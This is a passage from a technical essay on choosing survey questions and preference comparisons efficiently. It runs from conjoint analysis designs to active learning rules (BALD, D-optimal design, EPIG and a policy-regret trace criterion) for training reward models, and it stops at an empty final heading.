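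Toubia and Hauser tested their criterion on 1,000 random *M* matrices, first with equal and then with random weights. They also worked through a field experiment for a fast-food manager who has 24 restaurants in four districts and is considering a staff training programme and a display of product bundles.

| Case | Compared with | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| Electronics manufacturer | Orthogonal design | 9.8% |
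| Random combinations, equal weights | Orthogonal design | 9.2% |
| Random combinations and weights | Orthogonal design | 14.4% |
| Same, but the designer ignores the weights | Orthogonal design | 8.9% |
| Fast food, weights only | D-efficient design | 5.1% |
| Fast food, combinations and weights | D-efficient design | 30.5% |

Choosing the right combinations generally mattered more than weighting them. In the fifth row, the manager cares more about some effects than others. In the last row, the manager can afford at most one of the two initiatives. The relevant quantities are then the effects on sales of no change, training alone and bundles alone in each district, with extra weight on the district that has the most restaurants. These 12 quantities are very different from the individual effects that the D-efficient design estimates well, which helps explain the larger gain.

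These improvements are modest. A 10% lower variance shrinks the typical error by only about 5%. It is equivalent to having about 10% more respondents, so its value depends on what respondents cost. Toubia and Hauser had worked on specialised pharmaceutical surveys that paid each participant $250 and had to screen more than 50 people to find one who qualified, for a total of about $450 per respondent. For a survey of 300 people, they valued a 10% gain at $13,500 and a 30% gain at $40,500. *Agentic Economic Modeling* (2025) puts the marginal cost of an ordinary product study far lower, in the thousands of dollars, so a 10% saving might not pay for the analyst's time.

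The effort makes most sense when respondents are scarce experts, when a company will reuse the design many times, or when the decision depends on unusual combinations of partworths. A developer who pays doctors to compare medical answers could meet all three conditions. But the reductions in the table are calculated from design matrices, and Toubia and Hauser did not test whether the better surveys led managers to make better decisions.

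### Why choice questions need a guess at the answer

For ratings, the matrix (*X*′*X*)⁻¹ does not contain the partworths, so a researcher can find the best design without knowing people's preferences. For choices, the covariance matrix is approximately (*Z*′*PZ*)⁻¹, where *Z* is the design matrix adjusted for the choice probabilities and *P* is a diagonal matrix of those probabilities. The probabilities depend on the partworths, which the survey is meant to estimate.

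Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer carries more Fisher information when the pair splits people more evenly. A choice between a red bag and an otherwise identical black one is therefore most informative if customers don't care about colour, and less than a fifth as informative if they prefer black by three points. A rating scale doesn't have this problem, because respondents can report a preference of three points as easily as one of zero.

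Survey designers can assume that all the partworths are zero, which makes every option equally likely to be chosen and leads back to orthogonal designs. *The usefulness of Bayesian optimal designs for discrete choice experiments* calls this assumption unrealistic because it means that people have no preference for any level of any attribute. Designers can instead use estimates from a pilot study or from managers' judgement. A Bayesian design averages the error over a prior for the partworths, so that the survey performs reasonably well across their plausible range. When a survey offers "none of these", designers usually treat it as another option with a utility of zero.

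Vermeulen, Goos and colleagues (2010), in *Bayesian Conjoint Choice Designs for Measuring Willingness to Pay*, combined a Bayesian prior with a decision-related target. A customer's willingness to pay for a feature is the feature's partworth divided by the partworth of money, and they chose designs that minimise the summed variance of the estimated ratios. For a survey with 12 questions and three products in each, the D-optimal design had a 17% higher error on this criterion than their design, and two standard designs from commercial software had about twice the error or more. A company using the standard designs would therefore need roughly twice as many respondents for the same precision.

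Some of the targeted design's benefit came from avoiding absurd estimates. If a survey puts the price partworth near zero, dividing by it gives an enormous willingness to pay. In simulated surveys of 75 people, the targeted design had an average squared error of 0.139, compared with 0.262 for the D-optimal design. With the most extreme estimates removed, the gap narrowed, and the errors were 0.112 and 0.125. The targeted design still had the lower error when the true preferences differed from the prior, and it estimated the partworths nearly as well as the D-optimal design. Unlike the electronics redesign, it had to measure the price partworth well, because every willingness-to-pay ratio has that partworth as its denominator.

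### How balanced questions can bias the estimates

All the designs so far fix the questions before anybody answers. Adaptive conjoint analysis, developed by Sawtooth Software, instead bases each person's next question on their previous answers. In each question, the person sees two profiles and says which one they prefer and by how much. The main rule for choosing questions, called utility balance, is to pick a pair whose estimated utilities are as close as possible, on the theory that hard choices reveal more. In 2001 the method accounted for 37% of Sawtooth's sales.

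Hauser and Toubia (2005), in *The Impact of Utility Balance and Endogeneity in Conjoint Analysis*, showed that this rule biases the partworths. Suppose, for example, that a pocket is worth 20 points to a customer and a handle is worth 10. The first question compares a bag with only the pocket to a bag with only the handle. A correct answer would favour the pocket by 10 points, but the customer's answer is equally likely to be 15 points too high or 15 too low. The program then compares a plain bag to one with whichever feature now looks less valuable, because that looks like the more balanced question. For simplicity, assume the second answer is exact.

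| First answer | Second question | Estimate for pocket | Estimate for handle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket better by 25 | Handle or plain bag? | 10 + 25 = 35 | 10 |
| Handle better by 5 | Pocket or plain bag? | 20 | 20 + 5 = 25 |
| **Average estimate** | | **27.5** | **17.5** |
| **True value** | | **20** | **10** |

Both averages are too high, the smaller partworth by 75% and the larger by 37.5%. If the second question had always been about the pocket, the handle's estimates would have been −5 and 25, which average to the correct 10. The error in the first answer biases the estimates only because that answer also determines the next question. Hauser and Toubia compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. Similarly, a pair that looks exceptionally well balanced often does so because of an earlier error.

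They found the same pattern in a simulation of 1,000 respondents who answered 20 questions each about a laptop bag. The estimates were 11% to 18% too high, with the largest errors on the smallest partworths. One of the smallest was price, so dividing by it made the expensive features look less valuable than they were. Customers would have paid $150 for the most valuable feature, but the estimate was $142, so a company that could make it for $145 would wrongly have left it out. The bias disappeared when the program stopped balancing utilities, and also when the researchers kept the same questions but drew fresh errors for the answers.

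Balanced ratings were also less precise. If a person were exactly indifferent in every pair, all the correct answers would be zero. Those answers would still fit if every partworth were doubled or halved, so the survey couldn't measure the partworths' size. In the simulations, adaptive balancing was 26.5% less efficient than a fixed orthogonal survey. Harder questions also didn't make people answer more carefully. In data from real respondents, the estimated response error was 16% larger with the adaptive questions.

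Hauser and Toubia thought the bias would do limited practical harm, since it was about as large as ordinary response error and would affect only close decisions. Pooling data across people doesn't remove the bias. In another simulation, where people's tastes varied, the pooled estimates were 41% too low because the program had mostly asked about each feature when the person cared little for it.

Moderate balance helps with choice questions because an even split gives the most Fisher information. Perfect balance usually isn't best, though, since a pair of nearly identical bags splits people evenly but reveals little about how people value any attribute. Hauser and Toubia proved for two-option choices that the best questions become more balanced as people's answers become more accurate.

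### Cutting down the possible preferences

Polyhedral methods are another way to adapt questions. They represent each possible set of partworths as a point in space. If a person who makes no mistakes prefers a bag with a pocket to one with a handle, the pocket's partworth must be larger, which rules out every point where it is smaller. Each answer removes part of the space in this way, leaving a polyhedron, a shape with flat sides.

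Toubia, Simester and colleagues, in *Fast Polyhedral Adaptive Conjoint Estimation*, introduced a method for shrinking this region as fast as possible. Toubia, Hauser and Simester (2004), in *Polyhedral Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, developed a version for choices. For a question with two profiles, their program

1. finds the centre of the remaining region and fits an ellipsoid around it;
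2. finds the two points where the ellipsoid's longest axis meets the edge of the region, which represent two very different kinds of customer;
3. designs the profile that each of these customers would like best within a common budget, and asks the respondent to choose between them.

The answer cuts the region roughly in half, across the direction in which the researcher knows least. Toubia and colleagues call this choice balance and distinguish it from utility balance. The researcher can't predict the answer, but the respondent usually has a clear preference. These questions are easier to answer than choices between near-equals, and Hauser and Toubia found no sign that they produce the bias that affected balanced ratings.

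Mistakes are a bigger threat, as with minimax regret. Toubia and colleagues therefore use the region mainly to choose questions, and a statistical model that allows for errors can produce the final estimates. They simulated 1,000 people answering 16 questions each and compared four ways of choosing questions. The "customised" survey below is one survey for everybody, based on a simulated pilot study. The figures are typical errors as a share of the average partworth, so lower is better.

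| Answers | Tastes | Random | Orthogonal | Customised | Polyhedral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Similar | 0.446 | 0.692 | 0.769 | 0.418 |
| Accurate | Varied | 0.595 | 0.815 | 0.611 | 0.570 |
| Noisy | Similar | 1.027 | 0.964 | 1.018 | 1.033 |
| Noisy | Varied | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.883 | 0.928 |

Polyhedral questions did best of the methods when answers were accurate and worst when answers were noisy, though the noisy results differed little. Even random questions beat the orthogonal survey when answers were accurate, because orthogonal choice surveys are designed for people with no preferences. A business school used the polyhedral method to survey 354 potential students about new executive programmes, and the accuracy of their answers fell between the two simulated levels. The school used only this method, so the survey doesn't show whether another would have done better. Annotators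 who compare AI responses often disagree, so the results for accurate answers may not apply to them.

### Looking for the best product directly

Polyhedral methods are designed to estimate the partworths, whatever the manager plans to do with them. Some current work also doesn't account for what the company will decide. In *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences*, Fukuda and Inoue (2026) choose which products to show by multiplying the expected information gain by the chance that the person will answer at all. This discourages long lists that would be informative but that many people would skip.

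Ren and Scott (2017), in *Adaptive Questionnaires for Direct Identification of Optimal Product Design*, aim only to identify the most profitable product. They divide the space of partworths into regions, one for each product that could be the most profitable. As in the choice between models X and Y, accurate partworth estimates are neither necessary nor sufficient for choosing the best product. A rough estimate can fall in the right region, and a close one can land just outside it, especially if the region is thin.

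Their program looks for a question whose two answers are about equally likely, but whose answer would be predictable if the researcher knew which product was best. When answers are free of error, this amounts to maximising the information gained about which product is best. In the example of models X and Y, the question that splits the range at *w* = 0.4 gives a full bit of information about *w* but only 0.19 bits about which model is better. The question at *w* = 0.6 gives 0.65 bits about each, so Ren and Scott's rule would pick that one.

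Ren and Scott tested the rule on simulated customers choosing a bathroom scale from 2,455 feasible designs. The rival method combined utility balance with a rule for reducing the largest variance. It estimated the partworths better, but Ren and Scott's method was consistently better at finding the most profitable scale. *Nonparametric Discrete Choice Experiments with Machine Learning Guided Adaptive Design* (2023) presents a method that searches for the best product without estimating partworths at all.

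Ren and Scott's simulated customers made almost no mistakes, and noisy answers make the best product much harder to identify. But when customers barely respond to differences between products, many products earn similar profits, so choosing the second-best loses little. A rule that scores only whether the company finds the best product would keep selecting questions to distinguish between these products, while EVSI would give those questions almost no value.

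## Choosing comparisons to learn a reward model quickly

Ren and Scott could choose questions to identify the best product because they had a list of all the possible products. A developer training a reward model rarely has such a list, because the model will score millions of responses that don't exist yet. Most rules for choosing comparisons to train reward models are therefore designed for the more general goal of predicting people's preferences accurately from as few answers as possible.

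Developers usually apply these rules in rounds, a process called active learning. They generate a large pool of pairs, score each pair with a selection rule, send the highest-scoring pairs to annotators and retrain the reward model on the answers. Then they start again with a new pool.

The mathematics is close to that of a conjoint survey. Liu and colleagues describe a reward model as a language model that turns each prompt and response into a list of numerical features, plus a final layer that multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. One LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters produces 4,096 features. The weights correspond to partworths, and the score gap between two responses is the weighted sum of the differences in their features. If the features stay fixed, estimating the weights from comparisons is ordinary logistic regression.

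### Two reasons for a 50% prediction

Uncertainty sampling picks the pairs for which the reward model's predicted probability *p* is closest to 50%. This is the same as maximising the entropy of the answer,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 bit at 50% and 0.28 bits at 95%. The rule needs nothing except predictions, so it is cheap and works with any reward model.

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that people prefer one response to another for two reasons. It may have too little data to tell which response they prefer, in which case a few more answers could resolve the uncertainty. Or it may have plenty of data showing that people are evenly split, in which case another answer would teach it almost nothing. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic and the second aleatoric.

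Suppose several settings of the weights fit the answers so far, and that they imply the following score gaps between responses A and B.

| Pair | Possible score gaps | Predicted chance of A | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Information about the gap (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 or −3, equally likely | 50% | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0 for certain | 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 3 | +3 (80% likely) or −3 (20%) | 77% | 0.78 | 0.50 |
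| 4 | +3 for certain | 95% | 0.28 | 0 |

Uncertainty sampling can't distinguish pair 1 from pair 2. It also ranks pair 2 above pair 3, although another answer on pair 2 is useless. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives an everyday example: a system trying to learn someone's taste in films asks for their favourite ice cream. The answer is hard to predict but irrelevant to films.

### Bayesian active learning by disagreement

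The last column of the table comes from a rule called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), which Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, introduced. If *x* is a pair, *y* the answer, *D* the data so far and θ the model's parameters, BALD picks the pair with the highest mutual information between the answer and the parameters:

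$$I(\theta; y \mid x, D) = H[y \mid x, D] - E_{\theta}\big[H[y \mid x, \theta]\big]$$

The first term is the entropy that uncertainty sampling uses. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the parameters were known, so it measures only the noise in people's answers. For pair 1, the first term is 1 bit, but each possible gap gives a prediction of 95% or 5%, which has an entropy of 0.28 bits, so the difference is 0.72 bits. For pair 2, noise accounts for the whole bit, so the difference is 0. The highest scores go to pairs on which plausible parameter settings make confident but contradictory predictions, which is why the name includes "disagreement".

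This quantity equals the expected information gain about the parameters, but this form is much easier to compute. Calculating the gain directly would mean updating the distribution over the parameters for both possible answers to every pair, or 40,000 times for a pool of 20,000 pairs, and then measuring entropy across thousands of dimensions. Houlsby and colleagues' formula uses only the current distribution and the entropies of two-way choices.

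BALD requires a distribution over the reward model's parameters, whereas a conventional reward model has a single setting of them. It also scores pairs one at a time, so the 500 highest-scoring pairs may be near-copies of each other. A variant called BatchBALD avoids this by scoring the whole batch together.

BALD separates noise from missing data only as well as it models the noise. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance of a mistake depends only on the gap between two scores and shrinks as the gap grows. If annotators also make many mistakes on long medical answers because they skim them, BALD's noise term will be too small for those pairs, so it will select too many of them.

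### D-optimal design on the final layer

D-optimal design approaches the same goal through Fisher information. Let *d*<sub>i</sub> be the list of feature differences for pair *i* and *p̂*<sub>i</sub> the predicted chance of choosing the first response. The rule picks the batch *C* that maximises

$$\log\det\left[\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{past}} + \sum_{i \in C} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\, d_i d_i'\,\right]$$

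where 𝓘<sub>past</sub> is the information matrix from earlier answers. Maximising this determinant shrinks the region of plausible weights, as minimising D-error does in surveys.

For a single extra pair, the gain simplifies to

$$\log\left[\,1 + \hat p(1-\hat p)\; d'\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{past}}^{-1}\,d\,\right]$$

The factor *p̂*(1 − *p̂*) is largest when the predicted split is even. The other factor is the variance of the estimated score gap, which is small when earlier answers have already made the estimate precise. Suppose past answers provide 25 units of information about the weight on warmth and 1 unit about the weight on accuracy. One candidate pair differs by one unit in warmth alone, with a predicted split of 50 to 50, and its gain is log(1 + 0.25/25), or 0.010. Another pair differs by one unit in accuracy alone, with a predicted split of 80 to 20, and its gain is log(1 + 0.16), or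 0.148. Uncertainty sampling would choose the first pair, but D-optimal design would choose the second, whose gain is about 15 times as large.

In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) apply this rule to the final layer of neural reward models. They treat the features as fixed while choosing pairs, then retrain the whole reward model on the answers. They also point out the link to BALD. If the uncertainty about the weights is roughly Gaussian, its entropy depends on the log-determinant of the covariance, so reducing the log-determinant also reduces the entropy.

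There are too many possible batches to check them all. Shen and colleagues start by assuming that annotators will compare every pair in the pool. They then calculate how quickly the determinant would change as each pair's weight increased slightly, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast enough to choose comparisons while a user waits.

### Tests against other rules

Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules using features from three open language models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, and two sets of prompts, one about helpfulness and one about harmlessness. In each round, the rules selected 125 to 1,000 pairs from a pool of 20,000. An existing reward model stood in for the annotators. The researchers then checked how well each new reward model ranked 500 responses to the same prompt, and how good its top choice was.

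D-optimal design did best on both measures, whether or not it took past answers into account, and its results varied less between runs than those of uncertainty sampling, BatchBALD and the other rules. It also improved with smaller batches and more frequent retraining. Retraining on 10,000 answers took only a few minutes, because the reward model was a small network on top of ready-made features. All the rules learned faster when annotators could compare responses to different prompts, and uncertainty sampling gained the most. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) applied optimal design to robotics and control, where people compare whole sequences of actions. It picked comparisons in batches and reached comparable performance with significantly fewer of them.

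Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimal design is still aimed at the wrong thing. They want a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair, and for that the position of an estimate matters as well as its precision. If a score gap lies somewhere between 1 and 5, the estimate is imprecise but the winner is clear. If the gap lies between −0.2 and 0.3, the estimate is much more precise and the winner is unknown. Their greedy rule scores each pair by

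$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|$$

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.2 for the second, so it asks about the second. The half-width rewards missing data, as D-optimal design does, and subtracting the estimated gap rewards near-ties, as uncertainty sampling does.

Zhao and Jun prove that their rule can need far fewer answers. Take *d* pairs that share no features, where all the gaps are 1 except for a single small gap ε. A rule that always queries the pair with the least precise estimate spreads its queries almost evenly, and the number of answers it needs grows like *d*/ε². Zhao and Jun's rule stops querying a pair once its winner is clear, and the number it needs grows like *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a small gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 answers compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

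On real data the advantage was smaller. Zhao and Jun used human choices from a public dataset collected by Anthropic, trained only the final layer of the reward model, and averaged the results over 50 runs. Their rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than five baselines, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up with the new rule. Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to select the best of eight responses, and compared the selections using two other reward models. Their rule beat every baseline in this test, but its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller ones, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

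They also built an artificial problem in which uncertainty sampling fails badly. It had 60 easy pairs and 40 hard ones, and the hard pairs all depended on the same direction in feature space. Uncertainty sampling kept choosing the hard pairs, so it learned little about the other directions and left many of the easy pairs unsettled.

### When random selection is good enough

How much there is to gain from choosing comparisons carefully depends on how many can be collected. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated noisy comparisons among 100 items with hidden values and measured how closely the estimated values matched the true ones. Their best method for small and medium comparison budgets, Swiss InfoGain, uses earlier results to choose each round's pairs, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. It stopped automatically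 after fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average. Random pairs with a Bradley–Terry model needed more than 17,500 to beat it.

A hundred items make only 4,950 different pairs, so by that point the random method had asked about each pair three or four times on average. Choosing pairs carefully adds little when the budget covers every pair several times, but a developer's pool is normally much too large for such coverage. The simulation also left out features, so an answer about one item gave the model no direct information about similar items. Despite its name, Swiss InfoGain scores pairs by *p*(1 − *p*), a form of uncertainty sampling that gives a known tie the same score as a pair with no data.

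Random selection can also do well on a small budget. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, tested active selection in online DPO, where the policy being trained writes the responses and other models judge them. Their active rule chose the prompts on which the policy's output was most varied, then the pairs with the largest estimated score gaps. Compared with random selection, it didn't consistently increase how often judges preferred the trained policy, and each cycle took about 20 times as long. Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already relevant and varied, and that a well-trained language model needs only slight steering.

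Active selection did help with one fragile model, Gemma-2B. Under two of the judges, random selection lowered its average score on standard benchmarks by 10 to 12 points because some training runs collapsed, and active selection almost entirely prevented this. But the study covers only one active rule and models of up to 7 billion parameters. That rule also chose pairs with large gaps, the opposite of uncertainty sampling, so its failure is only weak evidence about BALD or D-optimal design.

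A rule for choosing comparisons can even do worse than random selection if it is designed for the wrong goal. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that two earlier methods designed to find the best responses did find them, but produced worse training data than random selection. Two excellent responses often differ too little for a model to learn much from the choice between them. The best data to collect also depends on how it will be used. In that study, the DeltaQwen rule matched or beat every other rule at producing data for DPO, but did far worse than random selection at producing data for reward models.

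Zhao and Jun used previously recorded human choices, with one fixed answer per pair, and the other experiments used simulated annotators or AI judges. The rules might rank differently with annotators whose mistakes don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

### Correcting confident mistakes

BALD and D-optimal design choose comparisons that reduce the model's uncertainty, so they can leave a confident but wrong estimate of a weight uncorrected. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) study this problem in robots that learn first from demonstrations and then from comparisons. Someone showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about its distance from a person nearby. A standard method would treat that distance as deliberate and begin the comparisons with a misleading estimate of how much it matters.

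An earlier method by the same researchers detects which features the demonstrations left underspecified, and uses a language model to flag features that are irrelevant to the task. Merker and colleagues use this diagnosis to rebuild the prior. They

1. keep the estimates for the features that the person demonstrated well;
2. make the prior flat for the underspecified features, as if there had been no demonstration of them;
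3. hold the weights on irrelevant features close to zero.

The robot then picks the comparison with the highest mutual information, as in BALD. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the underspecified features, the questions are mostly about those.

In simulations of two kitchen and desk tasks, the resulting behaviour scored on average 13.0% higher than with the standard prior after five comparisons, and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest advantage, 30.8%, came after four comparisons in a task where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them. Keeping the standard prior and only having the robot seek information about the neglected features worked less well. When the robot mistakenly flagged a well-demonstrated feature as neglected, it discarded good information.

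The robot can also tell the person which feature it needs to learn about. In a study with 12 participants, the new prior and these explanations each improved what the robot learned from ten comparisons per task, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier with explanations but didn't significantly prefer explanations overall. Some wanted to balance all the features themselves. The researchers gave the robot the correct diagnosis, so the study doesn't show how people would cope with a wrong one.

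Focusing people on one feature for too long can backfire. In the simulations with a single neglected feature, performance with explanations rose over the first few comparisons and then fell. If people consider only the distance to the person, their answers can't show how much of that distance they would give up to keep the cup away from the laptop.

### Aiming at chosen questions

Expected predictive information gain (EPIG) lets the developer say which predictions matter. It replaces BALD's interest in all the parameters with an interest in the answers to a set of target questions:

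$$\text{EPIG}(x) = E_{x_*}\Big[\,H[y_* \mid x_*, D] - E_{y}\,H[y_* \mid x_*, D, x, y]\,\Big]$$

Here *x*<sub>*</sub> is a target question drawn at random and *y*<sub>*</sub> is its answer. The bracket is the expected reduction in uncertainty about *y*<sub>*</sub> from hearing the answer *y* to the candidate question *x*. *When, Where, How* (2026) explains that a candidate scores highly if its possible answers would lead to different, confident predictions about the targets. A candidate scores low if its answer is already certain or has no bearing on the targets.

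*Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023), which introduced EPIG, shows that maximising it amounts to minimising the expected error on the targets, measured with the same logarithmic penalty that developers use to train reward models. EPIG is therefore the EVSI for someone whose only task is to forecast the target answers and whose forecasts are scored with that penalty. In the example of models X and Y, if the only target is the choice between them, EPIG gives each question the same score as Ren and Scott's rule.

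*VISTA* (Xu, Adams and colleagues, 2026) uses EPIG to learn a person's values from a few survey answers, then uses those values to steer a language model's choices. Its questions are adapted from the World Values Survey as choices between statements, such as whether or not religion is important in the respondent's life. The system represents each person by 32 numbers and keeps a distribution over them. To pick the next question, it draws 64 plausible profiles from this distribution, predicts each profile's answers to the candidate and target questions, and calculates how much the answer to each candidate would reveal about the targets. It asks the most informative candidate, updates the distribution and repeats until the best remaining question would reveal little compared with the first.

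Xu and colleagues tested this on 848 people in the United States and Britain. For each person, the system could choose from 131 questions and had to predict the answers to eight others. A person's full set of answers made these predictions more accurate, and the study measured how much of that improvement a short interview could recover. One question recovered 43.5% and two recovered 70.1%. The system stopped after about eight questions on average, having recovered 93.5%. A standard adaptive test, which places each person on a single scale, recovered at most 42.2%, even with its best stopping threshold.

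Much of that difference may come from the 32 numbers rather than the choice of questions, because each system also made its own predictions. A single scale can hardly describe someone's views on religion, immigration and science all at once. On a second survey, about medicine, risk and general beliefs about the world, the system asked roughly a quarter of the available questions and recovered 62.5% of the improvement, a result statistically indistinguishable from the standard test's.

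### Credit for learning what no action depends on

Houlsby and colleagues describe information-based rules as "agnostic to the decision task at hand", so these rules can waste questions when the developer knows which decision the answers will inform. Suppose the two policies that a developer might release differ in accuracy and warmth but use the same amount of formatting. If the estimates of the weights are uncorrelated, the determinant of their covariance matrix is the product of their variances, so halving the variance of either the formatting weight or the accuracy weight halves the determinant. Both reductions therefore score equally under D-optimal design, and also under BALD, at half a bit each, even though the formatting weight can't affect which policy is better.

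EPIG avoids this if the developer picks suitable targets, but it still scores a question by the information it gives about each target separately. *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes* (2026) gives an example with two pairs of patients. The treated patient has better mobility in both pairs, but has less pain in one and more pain, by the same amount, in the other. Asking how much people care about pain would help to predict which outcome they prefer in each pair, so the question gets a positive EPIG score. But the effects on pain cancel in the average, so the answer wouldn't help someone deciding by the average benefit.

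Zhao and Jun's rule also doesn't account for the stakes, because it counts every wrong winner as equally bad. In their example with 100 pairs, about half of the 200 answers go to the one pair whose responses differ by only 0.1 points of utility. A mistake on any other pair would lose ten times as much. They defend this aim by arguing that a reward model should rank all the responses, not just find the best one, since training uses the whole ranking. But they leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the policy trained on it, which is the starting point for criteria based on the policy's quality.

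## Choosing comparisons to improve the trained policy

Some errors in a reward model change what the policy writes much more than others, so Han and colleagues choose comparisons by their effect on the final policy. They score a policy by the usual objective, average reward minus β times the drift from the starting policy, but use people's true rewards instead of estimated ones. The shortfall, a form of regret, is the gap between the best possible score and the trained policy's score.

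Their pipeline has four steps:

1. The starting policy writes several responses to each prompt. Eight responses make 28 possible pairs.
2. The developer calculates a probability for every pair, considering all the prompts together.
3. The developer draws as many pairs as the budget allows and sends them to annotators.
4. DPO trains the policy on the answers.

A more common approach is to generate two responses per prompt and label that pair. Han and colleagues instead choose from a larger pool. They choose all the pairs before any answers arrive, which suits companies that send work to annotators in large batches but means early answers can't guide later questions.

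### How estimation errors lower the policy's score

The shortfall equals β times the KL divergence of the trained policy from the best one. For the two South Africa responses, with β = 1 and a true gap of one point, the best policy names Ramaphosa 64% of the time. If training implies a gap of 0.5, the policy names Ramaphosa 52% of the time and the shortfall is 0.031. If training implies a gap of 0.75, which halves the error, the policy names him 59% of the time and the shortfall drops to 0.0075, about a quarter of what it was.

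A real policy has many parameters, so the error is a list of numbers, Δ. Close to the best policy, the same squared relationship holds:

$$\text{shortfall} \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Delta' I\,\Delta$$

The matrix *I* measures how much the policy's probabilities change when its parameters move in a given direction. In the simplest version of the theory, the policy scores each response by a weighted sum of its features. *I* is then the covariance of those features among the responses that the best policy writes to a prompt, averaged over prompts. If these responses vary widely in how detailed they are but have similar formatting, an error in the weight on detail changes the policy much more than an equal error in the weight on formatting.

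A second matrix, Σ, describes the chosen pairs. For each pair, take the list of feature differences between the two responses, multiply it by β, and form the matrix of all products of its entries. Σ is the average of these matrices. It is large in a direction if the paired responses tend to differ in that direction. As in a conjoint survey, the covariance of the estimation errors is roughly proportional to Σ⁻¹/*n*, where *n* is the number of answers. Averaging Δ′*I*Δ over these errors multiplies their variances and covariances by the matching entries of *I* and adds up the results, so

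$$\text{average shortfall} \;\propto\; \frac{1}{n}\,\text{trace}\left(I\,\Sigma^{-1}\right)$$

This has the same form as Toubia and Hauser's M-error, with *I* in place of the manager's weighted list of quantities. Han and colleagues replace the inverse with a pseudoinverse, which leaves out changes that comparisons can't reveal, such as adding the same amount to every response's score. These changes don't affect the policy either.

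Since the shortfall is proportional to 1/*n*, a design that halves the trace is worth about as much as twice the labelling budget.

### An example with two directions

Suppose that only detail and warmth matter, and that each comparison measures one of them, equally well. If the best policy's responses vary three times as much in detail as in warmth, the importances of the two directions are 9 and 1, because *I* contains variances. When detail gets a share *w* of the labels and warmth gets the rest, the trace is

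$$\frac{9}{w} + \frac{1}{1-w}$$

An equal split gives 18 + 2 = 20. The best split is proportional to the square roots of the importances, 3 to 1, which gives 12 + 4 = 16.

| How the developer splits the labels | Importances 9 and 1 | Importances 100 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 20 | 202 |
| In proportion to importance | 20 | 202 |
| In proportion to its square root | 16 | 121 |

In the middle row, giving detail nine times as many labels as warmth is no better than ignoring importance, because it leaves the estimate for warmth too imprecise. Each extra label on a direction helps less than the one before, so it is better to favour the important direction only moderately.

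With importances of 9 and 1, the best split needs 20% fewer labels than an equal split to reach the same shortfall. With importances of 100 and 1, it needs 40% fewer. D-optimal selection would split the labels equally in both cases because it doesn't account for importance.

Compared with an equal split, the best plan can reduce the number of labels needed by at most a factor of *d*, the number of directions. An equal split gives each direction 1/*d* of the labels. Even if a developer could use all the labels for every direction at once, each variance, and therefore the trace, would fall only by a factor of *d*. With two directions, the best plan therefore needs at least half as many labels as an equal split, however much the importances differ. With importances of 10,000 and 1, the trace is 20,002 for an equal split and 10,201 for the best plan, which is close to this limit. If all the directions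 are equally important, an equal split is already the best plan.

This ceiling doesn't apply when a good design is compared with a careless selection. If only one label in a hundred measured detail, the trace with importances of 9 and 1 would be about 901. Much of the benefit of a good design may come from avoiding this kind of neglect.

### Upper and lower bounds

Han and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the shortfall in terms of the trace. With DPO and enough answers, the shortfall is at most a constant times trace(*I*Σ⁻¹)/*n*, with probability at least 1 − δ. For any way of turning the answers into a policy, the shortfall averaged over a prior for the true parameters is at least β/2 times the average of the same trace, divided by *n*. A better training algorithm therefore can't make up for pairs that fail to measure an important direction.

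The upper and lower bounds both depend on the design's trace, but they are far apart. The constant in the upper bound includes the number of learnable directions divided by δ. With 128 directions and δ = 5%, that factor alone is 2,560. The theory is a good reason to prefer a design with a smaller trace, but it doesn't show that reducing the trace by 20% will reduce the shortfall by 20%.

Part of this looseness comes from how Σ treats lopsided pairs, where one response is the obvious winner. Answers on these pairs carry less Fisher information than answers on even pairs, but Σ weights both equally if the features differ by the same amount within each pair. The developer therefore doesn't need to guess the rewards before collecting any answers, but may use some labels on lopsided pairs.

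The developer still needs to know *I*, which depends on the best policy, and nobody knows that policy in advance. The plug-in design instead calculates both matrices from the starting policy. Han and colleagues prove that if the starting parameters are close enough to the best ones, the plug-in design's trace is at most a fixed multiple of the smallest possible trace, and that this multiple approaches one as the distance shrinks. The guarantee is weaker when β is small, because a weaker penalty on drift moves the best policy further from the starting policy.

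To approximate the plug-in design for a language model, the researchers take each response's features from the starting model's last hidden layer and estimate *I* from how these features vary among the responses to each prompt. They then use the Frank–Wolfe optimiser to search for the pair probabilities that give the smallest trace. The optimiser repeatedly shifts probability towards the pairs that would reduce the trace fastest.

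### Tests of the trace criterion

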